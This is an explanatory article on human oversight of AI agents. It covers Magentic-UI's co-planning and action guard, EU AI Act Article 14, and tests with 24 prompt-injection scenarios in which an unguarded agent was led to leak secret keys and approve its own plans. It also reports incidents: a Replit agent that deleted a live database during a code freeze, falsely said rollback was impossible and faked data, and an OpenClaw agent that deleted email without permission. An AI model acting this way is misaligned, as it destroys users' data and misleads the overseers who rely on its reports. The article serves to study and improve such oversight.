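# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI agents that act in the outside world

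## AI agents, the two risks, and the argument for human control

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results. Agents now send email, run commands on computers, spend money and change data. Human-in-the-loop oversight means any arrangement that lets a person shape, approve, stop or check what an agent does. Its supporters worry about two risks: the agent may do something its user never wanted, or someone else may turn it against its user. Whether a person can prevent either depends a good deal on what that person is shown, when, and how often.

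### How an agent works

Suppose someone types, "Book me a train from Leeds to London on Thursday, arriving before ten, for under £120." A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a ticket site by itself. A developer connects the model to a program that gives it tools, in this case a web browser, and turns some of its text into clicks and keystrokes. When the model writes a request to open the ticket site, the program opens the site and returns the page's contents. The model reads the list of trains, picks the 7:15 and receives the next page. This cycle continues through seat choice, passenger details and payment until the model reports that the job is finished or something stops it.

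*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cycle to one line of code: while the model decides to continue, execute the next step. The developer chooses which tools are available, and the model selects which of them to use, when and how. Because nobody writes the sequence in advance, an agent can cope with a sold-out train, but nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, treats agency as a matter of degree, with a system being more agentic the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision".

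A chatbot can also get the train times wrong, but its mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person may well notice it while buying the ticket. When an agent makes the same mistake, it buys the ticket itself. The money is then spent, and the agent may build on the error by booking a hotel room for the wrong night and telling a colleague the wrong arrival time.

### Misaligned action and adversarial manipulation

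*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a system built to keep the user involved, calls the two risks "misaligned actions and adversarial manipulation".

A misaligned action is one that the user did not want or authorise and that no outside attacker caused. For example, the booking agent might find nothing under £120 and pay £190, or cancel a ticket the user already holds to get a discount. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy what she needs to make a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys her an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late to get a refund.

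Adversarial manipulation means getting an agent to act against its user's interests through content or people it encounters while working. For example, someone might add a line of text to a resale site instructing any visiting agent to enter the card number in a different form. An indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in a web page, email or other material. Manipulation also includes ordinary persuasion, such as a seller in a chat window talking the agent into a worse deal.

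Incompetence alone is not misalignment. An agent that searches for twenty minutes and reports that no trains run on Thursday has wasted the user's time, but it has done nothing outside its permission. The distinction is less clear when the agent misreads a calendar and buys a ticket for Friday. Incompetence caused that action, but the action is still misaligned because the user authorised a Thursday ticket. The definition depends only on the action and what the user allowed, so the user can apply it without knowing what happened inside the model, which they have no way to find out.

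Shavit and colleagues divide the risks differently, into failures, where the agent misses its objective or reaches it in a harmful way; vulnerabilities, where an attacker can co-opt it; and abuses, where someone uses it to do harm. Their "failure" category includes both the useless search and the Friday ticket. The argument for user control does not cover abuse, because the person in the loop is the one causing the harm.

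A more capable agent will search better, but it will still have to work out how much it may spend, and it will still read pages that strangers wrote.

### The argument for human control

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents sometimes act against their user's intent.
2. Agents read material written by others, and some of those others want to steer them.
3. Some actions cannot be undone.
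4. The user knows what was meant and what was authorised.
5. A person can notice trouble in time, at an acceptable cost.

If these hold, a person should be able to step in before an agent does something serious, and not only hear about it afterwards.

AI agents sometimes make mistakes, and longer tasks make the problem worse. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent often has to get a long sequence of actions right to succeed, so rare errors compound. For example, an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right and never corrects itself would complete a fifty-step task without error about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Most errors will be harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

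Manipulation is a separate risk, because even an agent that understood its user perfectly would be exposed to it. Mitchell and colleagues describe an attacker who instructs an agent to pass on confidential information and uses it to harm the user's reputation or finances, or to choose further victims. Shavit and colleagues expected protecting agents from hijacking to be a significant challenge, but they acknowledge that none of their recommended practices covers it.

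Irreversibility is often awkward to handle when an agent is stopped partway through a task. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who shuts down an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has already sent two invitations. Stopping the agent does not recall them. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen, but concede that this gets harder as tasks become more complicated.

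The premise about the user's knowledge holds for what a request meant, but it is less reliable for what an action will do. People leave most of what they want unsaid; as Shavit and colleagues remark, nobody wants to tell their life story to get help baking a cake. So the user is the one to ask when a request is unclear. But users also hand over work they could not do themselves, such as specialised programming. Such a user knows that she wanted only the old files deleted, but may have no idea whether the command on the screen will delete others too.

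Most of the dispute is about whether a person can notice trouble in time without oversight becoming too burdensome, and the incidents and experiments that follow test that premise. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980 that gives it some support. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is not a close match for overseeing a booking agent, because those people had training and independent instruments to compare, while the agent's user has a browser window and other things to do.

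A good deal of research on people working with AI weighs against the argument for human control. Mozannar and colleagues cite randomised trials in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot raised productivity, but also a large body of studies in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, because the people relied on the AI too much or too little. Shavit and colleagues warn that a user may lack the context to understand an action she is approving, and that she has less time for each action if she has to approve many. They add that the record of an agent's reasoning can run to thousands of words per action, and that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, so even a patient reader may come away with false confidence.

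The argument for human control fails if the person overseeing the agent cannot spot a bad action. Their review then only adds delay, and perhaps gives others someone to blame when something goes wrong.

### Four kinds of oversight

"A person in the loop" can mean quite different jobs. Four come up again and again, and each has its own target.

| Kind of oversight | What the person does | Failure it is meant to catch |
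|---|---|---|
| Co-planning | Reviews and edits the agent's plan before any action | A misunderstood request: the wrong day, the wrong site, a step the user would never allow |
| Action approval | Allows or refuses one proposed action while the agent waits | A single harmful or irreversible step, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent email |
| Live monitoring | Watches the agent work and can pause it, correct it or take over | Drift away from the task, including drift that begins after the agent reads a hostile page |
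| Final review | Checks the result, and perhaps the record of steps, after the agent has finished | A wrong or incomplete result, and unauthorised actions that someone can still reverse |

The request that an agent makes during action approval is a permission prompt.

Timing explains most of the gaps. Co-planning happens before the agent has read anything on the web, so an approved plan to "open the ticket site and buy the cheapest morning train" looks the same whether or not the site is malicious. The user can reduce the risk by naming the site, but can do little else at that stage. Action approval comes in time to stop a bad payment, but it shows only one step, and a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a bad result. Live monitoring covers everything in principle, but it takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. Final review is easy to schedule, since the person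 chooses when to do it, but it comes too late for anything irreversible. Shavit and colleagues conclude that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

Two other safeguards work alongside these and do not depend on the user's attention at every step. An automated action check is a model or rule that decides before execution whether an action goes ahead, stops or passes to a person. It is faster and cheaper than human monitoring, but Shavit and colleagues warn that a prompt injection which hijacks the agent may also hijack the model that checks it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. A prepaid card with £120 on it similarly limits spending. The agent could still buy the wrong ticket, but not a ticket to Japan that costs more than £120.

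### When a permission prompt is worth its cost

Interrupting the user costs something every time, and most of the interruptions will turn out to have been unnecessary. A simple rule helps to decide which ones to keep. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, *r* the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the person stops) and *c* the cost of the person's attention. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the harmful actions that slip past the person still cost *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, and the attention costs *c* on top. The prompt is worth having when the second total is smaller than the first, which comes down to:

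**p × r × L > c**

In an example with invented figures, a booking agent is about to spend £120 on a non-refundable ticket. There is a 2% chance that something is wrong with the purchase, and a user who reads the approval prompt would catch 70% of such errors. Reading it takes twenty seconds, which is worth about 17p to a user who values their time at £30 an hour. The prompt prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × £120, or £1.68, which is about ten times the value of the time spent reading it.

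If the agent also asks before every click on the way to the payment page, each extra prompt costs the same 17p but saves less than a tenth of a penny, because a wrong click costs perhaps £1 in lost time and happens once in a thousand clicks. After thirty of these prompts, the user may also start pressing "allow" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. If the catch rate on the payment prompt then drops from 70% to 5%, its expected saving falls to 12p, which is less than the prompt costs, although neither the payment nor the risk has changed.

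So *r* depends on how many other prompts the user has seen, and anyone who uses a fixed value will end up asking too often. Attackers also complicate the calculation. A misread calendar is more or less an accident, but a person who plants instructions on a page can choose an action that looks routine because users approve routine actions with little scrutiny. The rule also weighs the user's attention against a loss that someone else may bear. An email that exposes a client's medical history harms the client far more than the sender, so users left to themselves will check such actions too seldom.

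### Who has proposed human control, and why

Shavit and colleagues wrote OpenAI's white paper when GPT-4 was the current model. It could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and they were setting out practices for agents still to come. They argue that some decisions, such as a large financial transaction that nobody can reverse, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and that the user should approve these in advance. In the cost rule, such decisions have a small *p* and an enormous *L*. They also propose that agents "time out" until a person reauthorises them, that users get a ledger of the agent's actions, and that users can always switch the agent off.

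Their argument is partly about responsibility. In the cheesecake story, the model's developer, the company running the agent, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Agreed practices would show who had failed to do their part. One of the paper's open questions is how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", and it lists minimum review times as a possible remedy.

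Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, go further and argue that fully autonomous agents should not exist. They define five levels of autonomy, ranging from systems in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to systems in which the model creates and runs new code. They used product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to assess how increasing autonomy affects fourteen values. They found that risks to safety, security, privacy and flexibility rise with autonomy. The results for efficiency and assistiveness were mixed, with benefits growing too. They see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control and can still say "no".

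This argument rests on classification and foreseeable harms. Mitchell and colleagues did not count accidents at each level, so they have not measured how much risk rises with autonomy. The paper also describes the top level in two ways. In the ladder, it covers any model that creates and executes new code, which would include Magentic-UI, a system whose purpose is to keep the user involved. Elsewhere, full autonomy means writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent inside a good sandbox. The narrower definition makes the position easier to defend, but much then depends on how well the constraints hold. Mitchell and colleagues also reply to those who want fully autonomous artificial general intelligence for science or economic growth, arguing that people should keep some control over such a system too.

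The European Union has passed a law requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the requirement does not cover every agent and is not yet in force. Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. These are mostly powers to monitor and intervene, and Article 14 contains no general rule that a person must approve each action. The closest is a rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The stated aim also differs from OpenAI's. Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and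 fundamental rights, including those of people who may never have used the system, such as job applicants, whereas the cheesecake story is about a user who did not get what she asked for.

The duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

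Whether a general-purpose agent falls under Article 14 depends on what its provider says it is for. The European Commission's answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's ordinary rules for AI systems cover agents, and that the high-risk requirements apply only to agents classified as high-risk. A tool that only books trains would normally not be. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what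 the Act means.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The case for human control is also weakened by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. An overseer who is aware of the bias may still have too many prompts to review each one carefully.

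## Magentic-UI, a system built to keep the user involved

Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI, a web agent, to study how people and agents work together, and released it as open-source software in May 2025. Mozannar and colleagues described it in full that July. Agents at the time did worse than people at browsing, programming and research. Mozannar's team argues that people can still get useful work out of these agents if each side contributes what it is good at and the user keeps control.

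The team also predicts that human involvement will remain essential even as agents improve. It argues that people will want to keep their own agency, clear up ambiguities that nobody foresaw and guide agents as the world changes. None of these reasons depends on agents making mistakes. A flawless booking agent would still have to find out whether its user would rather arrive early or save £20. The team ran several experiments to test its claim about imperfect agents, but they hardly bear on this prediction.

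### Planning together and handing over control

The user types a request on one side of the screen and sees the agent's browser on the other. Magentic-UI is a team of agents. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, makes the plan and assigns steps to the others, which browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. The software treats the user as one more member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user just as it does to the other agents.

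Magentic-UI starts with co-planning. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks the user a question. Otherwise it writes a plan, which is a list of steps in plain English, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit, add, delete or reorder the steps, or type a comment and get a new version. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Because plans are written in plain English, they cannot branch or run two steps at once. Program code would allow more complicated plans, but many users would struggle to read it.

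An editable plan lets users add knowledge the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a new Surface laptop charger. Looking on Amazon is a reasonable plan, but a user who believes that only Microsoft sells the official charger can change the site in the plan before the agent starts.

An accepted plan only loosely restricts the agent. The browsing agent can take several actions within one step, and change course after an error, without going back to the Orchestrator. The designers often found it doing more than the step described. The Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, perhaps because a site is down, the Orchestrator writes a new one and waits for the user to approve it. This pause later provided most of the protection in the security tests.

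While the agent is working, the user can watch it, pause it, or take control immediately by clicking inside its browser. The user can then fix something and hand control back. The designers call this co-tasking. The agent can also ask the user for help, for example to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out) or to choose a substitute for a sold-out product.

It is hard to know when an agent should interrupt the user. To decide, Magentic-UI's Orchestrator relies on a short written description of the user, which it reads when it assigns work. According to this description, the user can clarify the task or help when the agents are stuck, but the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents first. The designers chose the wording by trying the system out, since they had no data on when to interrupt users.

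### How the action guard works

The action guard automatically checks whether an action needs the user's permission. If it does, the user gets a permission prompt. Otherwise, the action runs.

1. A developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button is maybe irreversible, and scrolling is never irreversible.
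2. When an agent proposes an action, the guard looks up the label. A "never" action runs immediately, and an "always" action produces a prompt that the user must accept or deny.
3. The guard sends a "maybe" action to a judge, which is a language model with its own instructions. The judge sees the proposed action and the history of the task. It considers whether the action could have real-world consequences, be hard to undo, affect data or privacy, or affect other people.
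4. The judge answers only "yes" or "no". A "yes" produces a prompt, a "no" lets the action run, and a judge that is unsure should answer "yes".

Suppose the user who wants the charger has changed the plan to Microsoft's shop and accepted it. Magentic-UI also lets users list the sites it may visit freely. If the shop is not on that list, the agent first asks to open it, giving the web address, the page title and its reason. It can then scroll the page without any check beyond the label. When it types "Surface charger" into the search box, the judge lets this through because its instructions give harmless searches as an example of something that needs no approval. The user may well be asked before the agent adds the charger to the cart, because the judge should be cautious when in doubt, even though a cart can be emptied. Typing an address or a card number needs approval because the information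 is sensitive, and the user may prefer to take over the browser and type it themselves. Clicking "Place order" also needs approval, because the instructions say that purchases do. If the user presses "Deny", the agent does not place the order.

The guard is weakest against clicks that look harmless. If a shop's "Continue" button actually places the order and the judge doesn't flag the click, the user never sees a prompt and so can't refuse. The guard stops a harmful click only if the judge flags it and the user then refuses it, so the share of harmful clicks it stops is the share the judge flags multiplied by the share of those that the user refuses.

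Mozannar and colleagues did not measure how often their judge was wrong, but *AgentTrust* (2026) reports error rates for a similar combination of fixed rules and a model judge. On a set of 630 actions, the rules alone missed 6.1% of the harmful ones. Adding the judge cut the misses to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. The rules already handled this kind of action well, so these results may overstate how well both the rules alone and the combination work in general.

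If a user refuses 70% of the harmful actions that reach them, the rules and the user together would stop about 66% of all harmful actions (0.939 × 0.7), and adding the judge would raise this only to 69% (0.991 × 0.7). Once the automated check flags nearly all harmful actions, most of the remaining failures are harmful actions that the user approves.

Users can also make Magentic-UI ask before every action. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the post announcing the system, describes this as the extreme setting. The post leaves open how to protect users without making them check everything the agent does.

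### Reviewing answers, saving plans and running tasks in parallel

When the agent finishes, the user gets a written answer and any files the agent made. The user can then review the work by opening each step of the plan to see its actions and screenshots, or ask a follow-up question. If answering takes more work on the web, Magentic-UI starts a new round of planning.

The user can then save the method as a plan. A language model writes the plan from the record of the task, including anything the user said, and the user can inspect, edit and rerun it. Microsoft Research found that retrieving a saved plan can be around three times as fast as generating a new one. Saved plans suit routine jobs, such as booking the same shuttle to work every day. The user also doesn't have to review a new plan each time, although the booking site may have changed since the last booking.

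Magentic-UI can run several tasks at once. A sidebar marks each task with a red dot if it needs the user, a spinning circle if it is in progress and a green tick if it is finished. The designers consider running tasks in parallel one of the keys to making agents worthwhile, because even mediocre agents can each make some progress while the user does something else. They acknowledge that the main limit is a person's capacity to oversee the agents. Nobody can watch five browsers closely, so a user who runs five tasks relies on permission prompts and final review.

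How long a task took may help users decide which results to check first. On WebVoyager, a test of 643 tasks on live sites such as Booking.com, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds on tasks it got right and 237 seconds on tasks it got wrong. The designers think it was probably trying one approach after another on the tasks it got wrong.

### The experiment with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues used GAIA, a set of questions that can require browsing, reading files and running code, to test whether help from a user improves results. One question asks for the check digit that an entry number in a botanical database would have if it were an ISBN. Every question has a single correct answer, so a program can mark the responses.

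In a test of 162 questions, a language model took the place of the user. This simulated user commented on the plan, helped when Magentic-UI asked, and supplied an answer if Magentic-UI came up with none. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o. In one version, the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model. In another, it was GPT-4o with access to a human-written plan for solving the question.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
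|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% | None | None |
| With a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| With a user holding side information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

With side information, the system completed about 35 more tasks than it did alone, and it asked for help about once every nine tasks. Mozannar's team thinks this shows that even light human feedback could help, at a fraction of the cost of having people do the tasks themselves.

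The simulated user helped more than the number of requests suggests. It also gave feedback on plans before the work began. In the version with side information, it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of them. If most of those answers were right, they would account for most of the 35 extra successes, and the experiment would be weaker evidence that agents make good use of advice. The written plans often contained the correct answer. The team instructed the simulated user to give only indirect guidance, but found that it revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI produced the final answer.

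The team calls the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But real users also misread questions, lose interest and step away. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give complete information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

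The results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Both studies used customer-service tasks, so they cannot show how far the GAIA figures are off, but they make the claim of a "lower bound" hard to defend.

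These scores are now out of date. Mozannar and colleagues put human performance on GAIA at 92%, and the best system on the GAIA leaderboard reached 93.36% in June 2026. The organisers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions, which the simulated-user experiment drew on, as "no longer informative". On WebVoyager, Magentic-UI's browsing agent scored 82.2% in 2025. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.4% for a single agent built on GPT-5.4. That agent replaced an older team of agents based partly on Magentic-UI, and success on Online-Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, rose from 67% to 83%.

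Agents still fail at many less common web tasks. On WebTailBench, a harder set that Microsoft researchers built, the GPT-5.4 agent took the right intermediate steps in 79.6% of tasks but got the outcome right in 57.4%.

A helper can add at most seven points to an agent that already scores 93% on GAIA, so the 2025 gain of more than twenty points cannot be repeated with the best current systems. The prediction that people will stay necessary may still hold, because a GAIA question has the same correct answer for every user, while much of what a user can tell an agent concerns preferences, money and permission.

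### What twelve users wanted

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. All of them knew something about agents, but none had tried Magentic-UI. They had to run three tasks at the same time: order a Hawaiian pizza, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site into a spreadsheet, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

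The participants disagreed about how many approvals they wanted, so no single setting of the action guard would have suited everyone, even in this small group. Six thought adding something to a cart was too low-risk to need a prompt. Two thought the number of prompts was about right, and two others would rather have too many than risk missing an important one. Participants agreed more about which actions deserved a prompt, naming payments, emails and subscriptions.

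The people who found some prompts excessive did not object to all interruptions. Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions about what they were looking for. One said it should ask about the budget and whether the user was vegan before recommending restaurants. Four wanted the option to change the plan on the spot, in addition to accepting or denying an action. Three found it too much to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

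Participants often edited plans before starting, usually to add personal preferences, and one called co-planning a favourite part of the system, citing safety. Changing the plan later was less reliable, and three participants were disappointed that the agent did not adopt their changes. Eight of the twelve said the system was slow, which was the most common complaint. Several wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

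Participants varied in how closely they checked the agent's work. One read the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at results as they came in. A third felt confident letting tasks run unattended because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. This participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." One remark is not much evidence, but it suggests that visible safeguards may lead some users to check less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) later used Magentic-UI to study how people verify an agent's work.

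The participants gave the system an average of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where about 68 is typical, but only five of the twelve agreed that they would like to use it frequently. An hour with new software is too short to show how carefully people read prompts after seeing many of them. The designers say that measuring any gain in productivity would take long controlled trials.

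In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced a successor to Magentic-UI that changes when the agent asks the user for input. The new system plans one step at a time, but users can still see what the agent is doing, take over, and approve actions at critical points. Its browsing model, Fara1.5, learned during training when to stop and ask. Awadallah and colleagues based that training on whether the user has already authorised the irreversible step, whether the request contains all the details of the task, and whether it contains the personal information that the site will require.

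If someone types only "book me a flight", Fara1.5 should ask for the missing details and then for permission to submit. If the request includes all the details and ends with "submit it", the model should not pause. This avoids asking questions that the user has in effect already answered. But the user gives that permission before the agent has opened the page, so, as when approving a plan, they don't know what the page contains.

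Models that decide for themselves when to stop can fail to stop. The previous model was trained to halt at every critical point, but *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that it stopped in time in 19 of 23 test tasks.

### The 24 attack scenarios

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system's safety with 24 scenarios. In some, the user asked for something risky. In others, a web page or file contained deceptive content or planted instructions for the agent. None of these requests or attacks succeeded with the default settings.

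| Kind of scenario | Number | What happened with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| The user directly asks for sensitive data | 4 | In three, the agent asked permission and then found no such file in the sandbox; in one, it carried out the request without asking, but the sandbox held nothing secret |
| Fake updates, sign-ups and error messages | 7 | In six, the agent made a new plan and waited for approval; in one, it left the site |
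| Instructions planted in files | 3 | In all three, the agent made a new plan and waited for approval |
| Instructions planted in web pages | 9 | In six, the agent made a new plan and waited for approval; in three, it ignored the instructions |
| The agent is told to approve its own plans | 1 | The system blocked access to its own control page |

The testers then switched off the safeguards in an experimental version running on GPT-4o. The fake updates and similar tricks still failed, because the model treated them as suspicious. But by varying the wording of planted instructions, the testers got the agent to give away secret keys, look for login codes in email and open its own control page to approve its actions.

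This comparison is good evidence that the safeguards together protect against planted instructions, but not that they help against fake updates, which failed with or without them. *Jev-Guard* (2026) had the same problem in a test of two automated action checks. No violations got through with either check, but none occurred without a check either, so the result is not evidence that either check prevents violations.

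The test also doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed, because approval, the sandbox and a fresh browser with no logged-in accounts were all turned on or off together. In 18 of the 24 scenarios, though, the agent stopped to ask the user something, and in 15 of those it was asking for approval of a new plan. This suggests that co-planning did the most to stop the attacks and that the action guard played a smaller part than one might expect.

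The results show that the agent consulted the user, which was enough for a scenario to count as safe. The test did not include the user's answer, so the results do not show that a user would have refused. Mozannar and colleagues also do not report what the new plans contained after the agent had read planted instructions. If a plan included the attacker's step, the user would have to notice it. That may be difficult, because the same request for approval also appears when a site is down or an article is behind a paywall. Three people in the user study already found some of these requests excessive.

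If a user did accept a bad plan, the other two safeguards would have to prevent harm. Mozannar's team says they would, because the sandbox and the fresh browser contained nothing worth stealing. In the three direct requests where the agent asked first, it could not find the file even with permission. But this protection lasts only while the browser stays empty. An agent cannot sort someone's email without access to the account, and once the user has logged in, an attacker who controls the agent has access too. Two participants in the user study wanted the system to know their passwords, and Microsoft now promotes Fara1.5 partly for its better handling of sites that require a login.

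The number of attempts was also small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 24 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12% (with 95% confidence, since 0.88^24 ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample, because the people who built the defences also wrote the attacks. A real attacker would also keep rewording an attack. The testers did this to get through with the safeguards off, but they do not report doing so against the default settings.

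### Whether websites should help set the rules

Magentic-UI's developers labelled clicks as possibly irreversible without knowing which buttons the agent would encounter, and the action guard's judge has to predict what each button does. Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building the Web for Agents* that approval needs vary too much between websites for this to work well. An online bank, for example, needs different approvals from a news article. They think website operators should help define these needs, since agent developers can only infer them.

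The VOIX system adds two elements to a web page's code. One lists the actions an agent may take, and the other contains the information it may see. The agent works from these declarations instead of having to interpret the whole page. Site developers decide what to expose and which actions are critical for safety. For example, a bank could state that one button moves money and another only refreshes the balance.

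Sixteen developers in six teams tried VOIX at a three-day event, and every team built a working application. Adding a blue triangle in a drawing program took 2.3 seconds with VOIX and 27 seconds with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which has to interpret the page itself. That speed would appeal to the Magentic-UI users who complained about waiting. The event used applications such as a fitness planner and a flashcard maker to test whether developers could learn the system, but it did not test whether safety labels from a site's owner prevent harmful actions.

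Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal creates work for developers, who have to decide which actions to declare and keep the declarations consistent with the visible site. This is hardest on large, old sites.

Website owners also have their own interests. A shop gains nothing from an extra pause before a purchase, and a fraudulent site would label its most harmful button harmless. An agent could safely let websites add approval prompts, but it should not let them remove any. Even an honest bank can't tell the agent whether the customer meant to send £50 or £500, although it can tell the agent that the transfer is irreversible.

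## Agents that deleted databases and email without asking

Magentic-UI's action guard holds a flagged action until the user answers. Many people run agents without such a mechanism, or with it switched off, and tell the agent to ask before doing anything important. Under this requested approval, a prompt appears only if the model follows the instruction. Under enforced approval, the program that carries out the model's commands withholds the action until a person allows it, whatever the model writes. A user may not notice the difference until the model fails to ask, as happened, without any attacker involved, to Jason Lemkin in July 2025 and Summer Yue in February 2026.

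### Replit and the code freeze

Replit hosts applications and lets users build them by describing them in ordinary language. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

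Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. heise's *Artificial intelligence* also describes a file of standing instructions, replit.md, which told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change beforehand. But the warnings and the file were only text for the model to read. SaaStr writes that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

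After its database queries returned no results, the agent ran "npm run db:push". Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match the application's code, which can delete data. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building for nine days.

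The agent's false statements about recovery could have done more damage. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent answered without being able to read Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. He had reason to distrust the agent's reports even before the deletion, because it had hidden bugs by inventing data and falsely reporting that almost everything was working, according to heise.

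If the software had held the command for approval, Lemkin would probably have refused it, even without understanding it, because the right answer to any prompt during a freeze is "no". On an ordinary day he might have approved the same command. SaaStr had not realised that the preview version of the app used the live database, so Lemkin could easily have thought the command affected only test data. A useful prompt would have had to state that the command would change live data, and preferably how many records it would remove.

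Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database, which holds the live data, but cannot modify the database itself. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves them.

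This would have prevented the deletion in July 2025 whether or not the model followed its instructions. But it protects only the database that Replit manages, and users can connect an app to an outside one. SaaStr also remained unsatisfied about the freeze, because a planning mode lets users talk to the agent safely but does not lock the code.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. According to her posts of 23 February 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a screenshot, she asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

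This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue's real inbox was much bigger and triggered compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue's instruction to wait was lost, but the agent still had the job of sorting the inbox, and it began deleting email.

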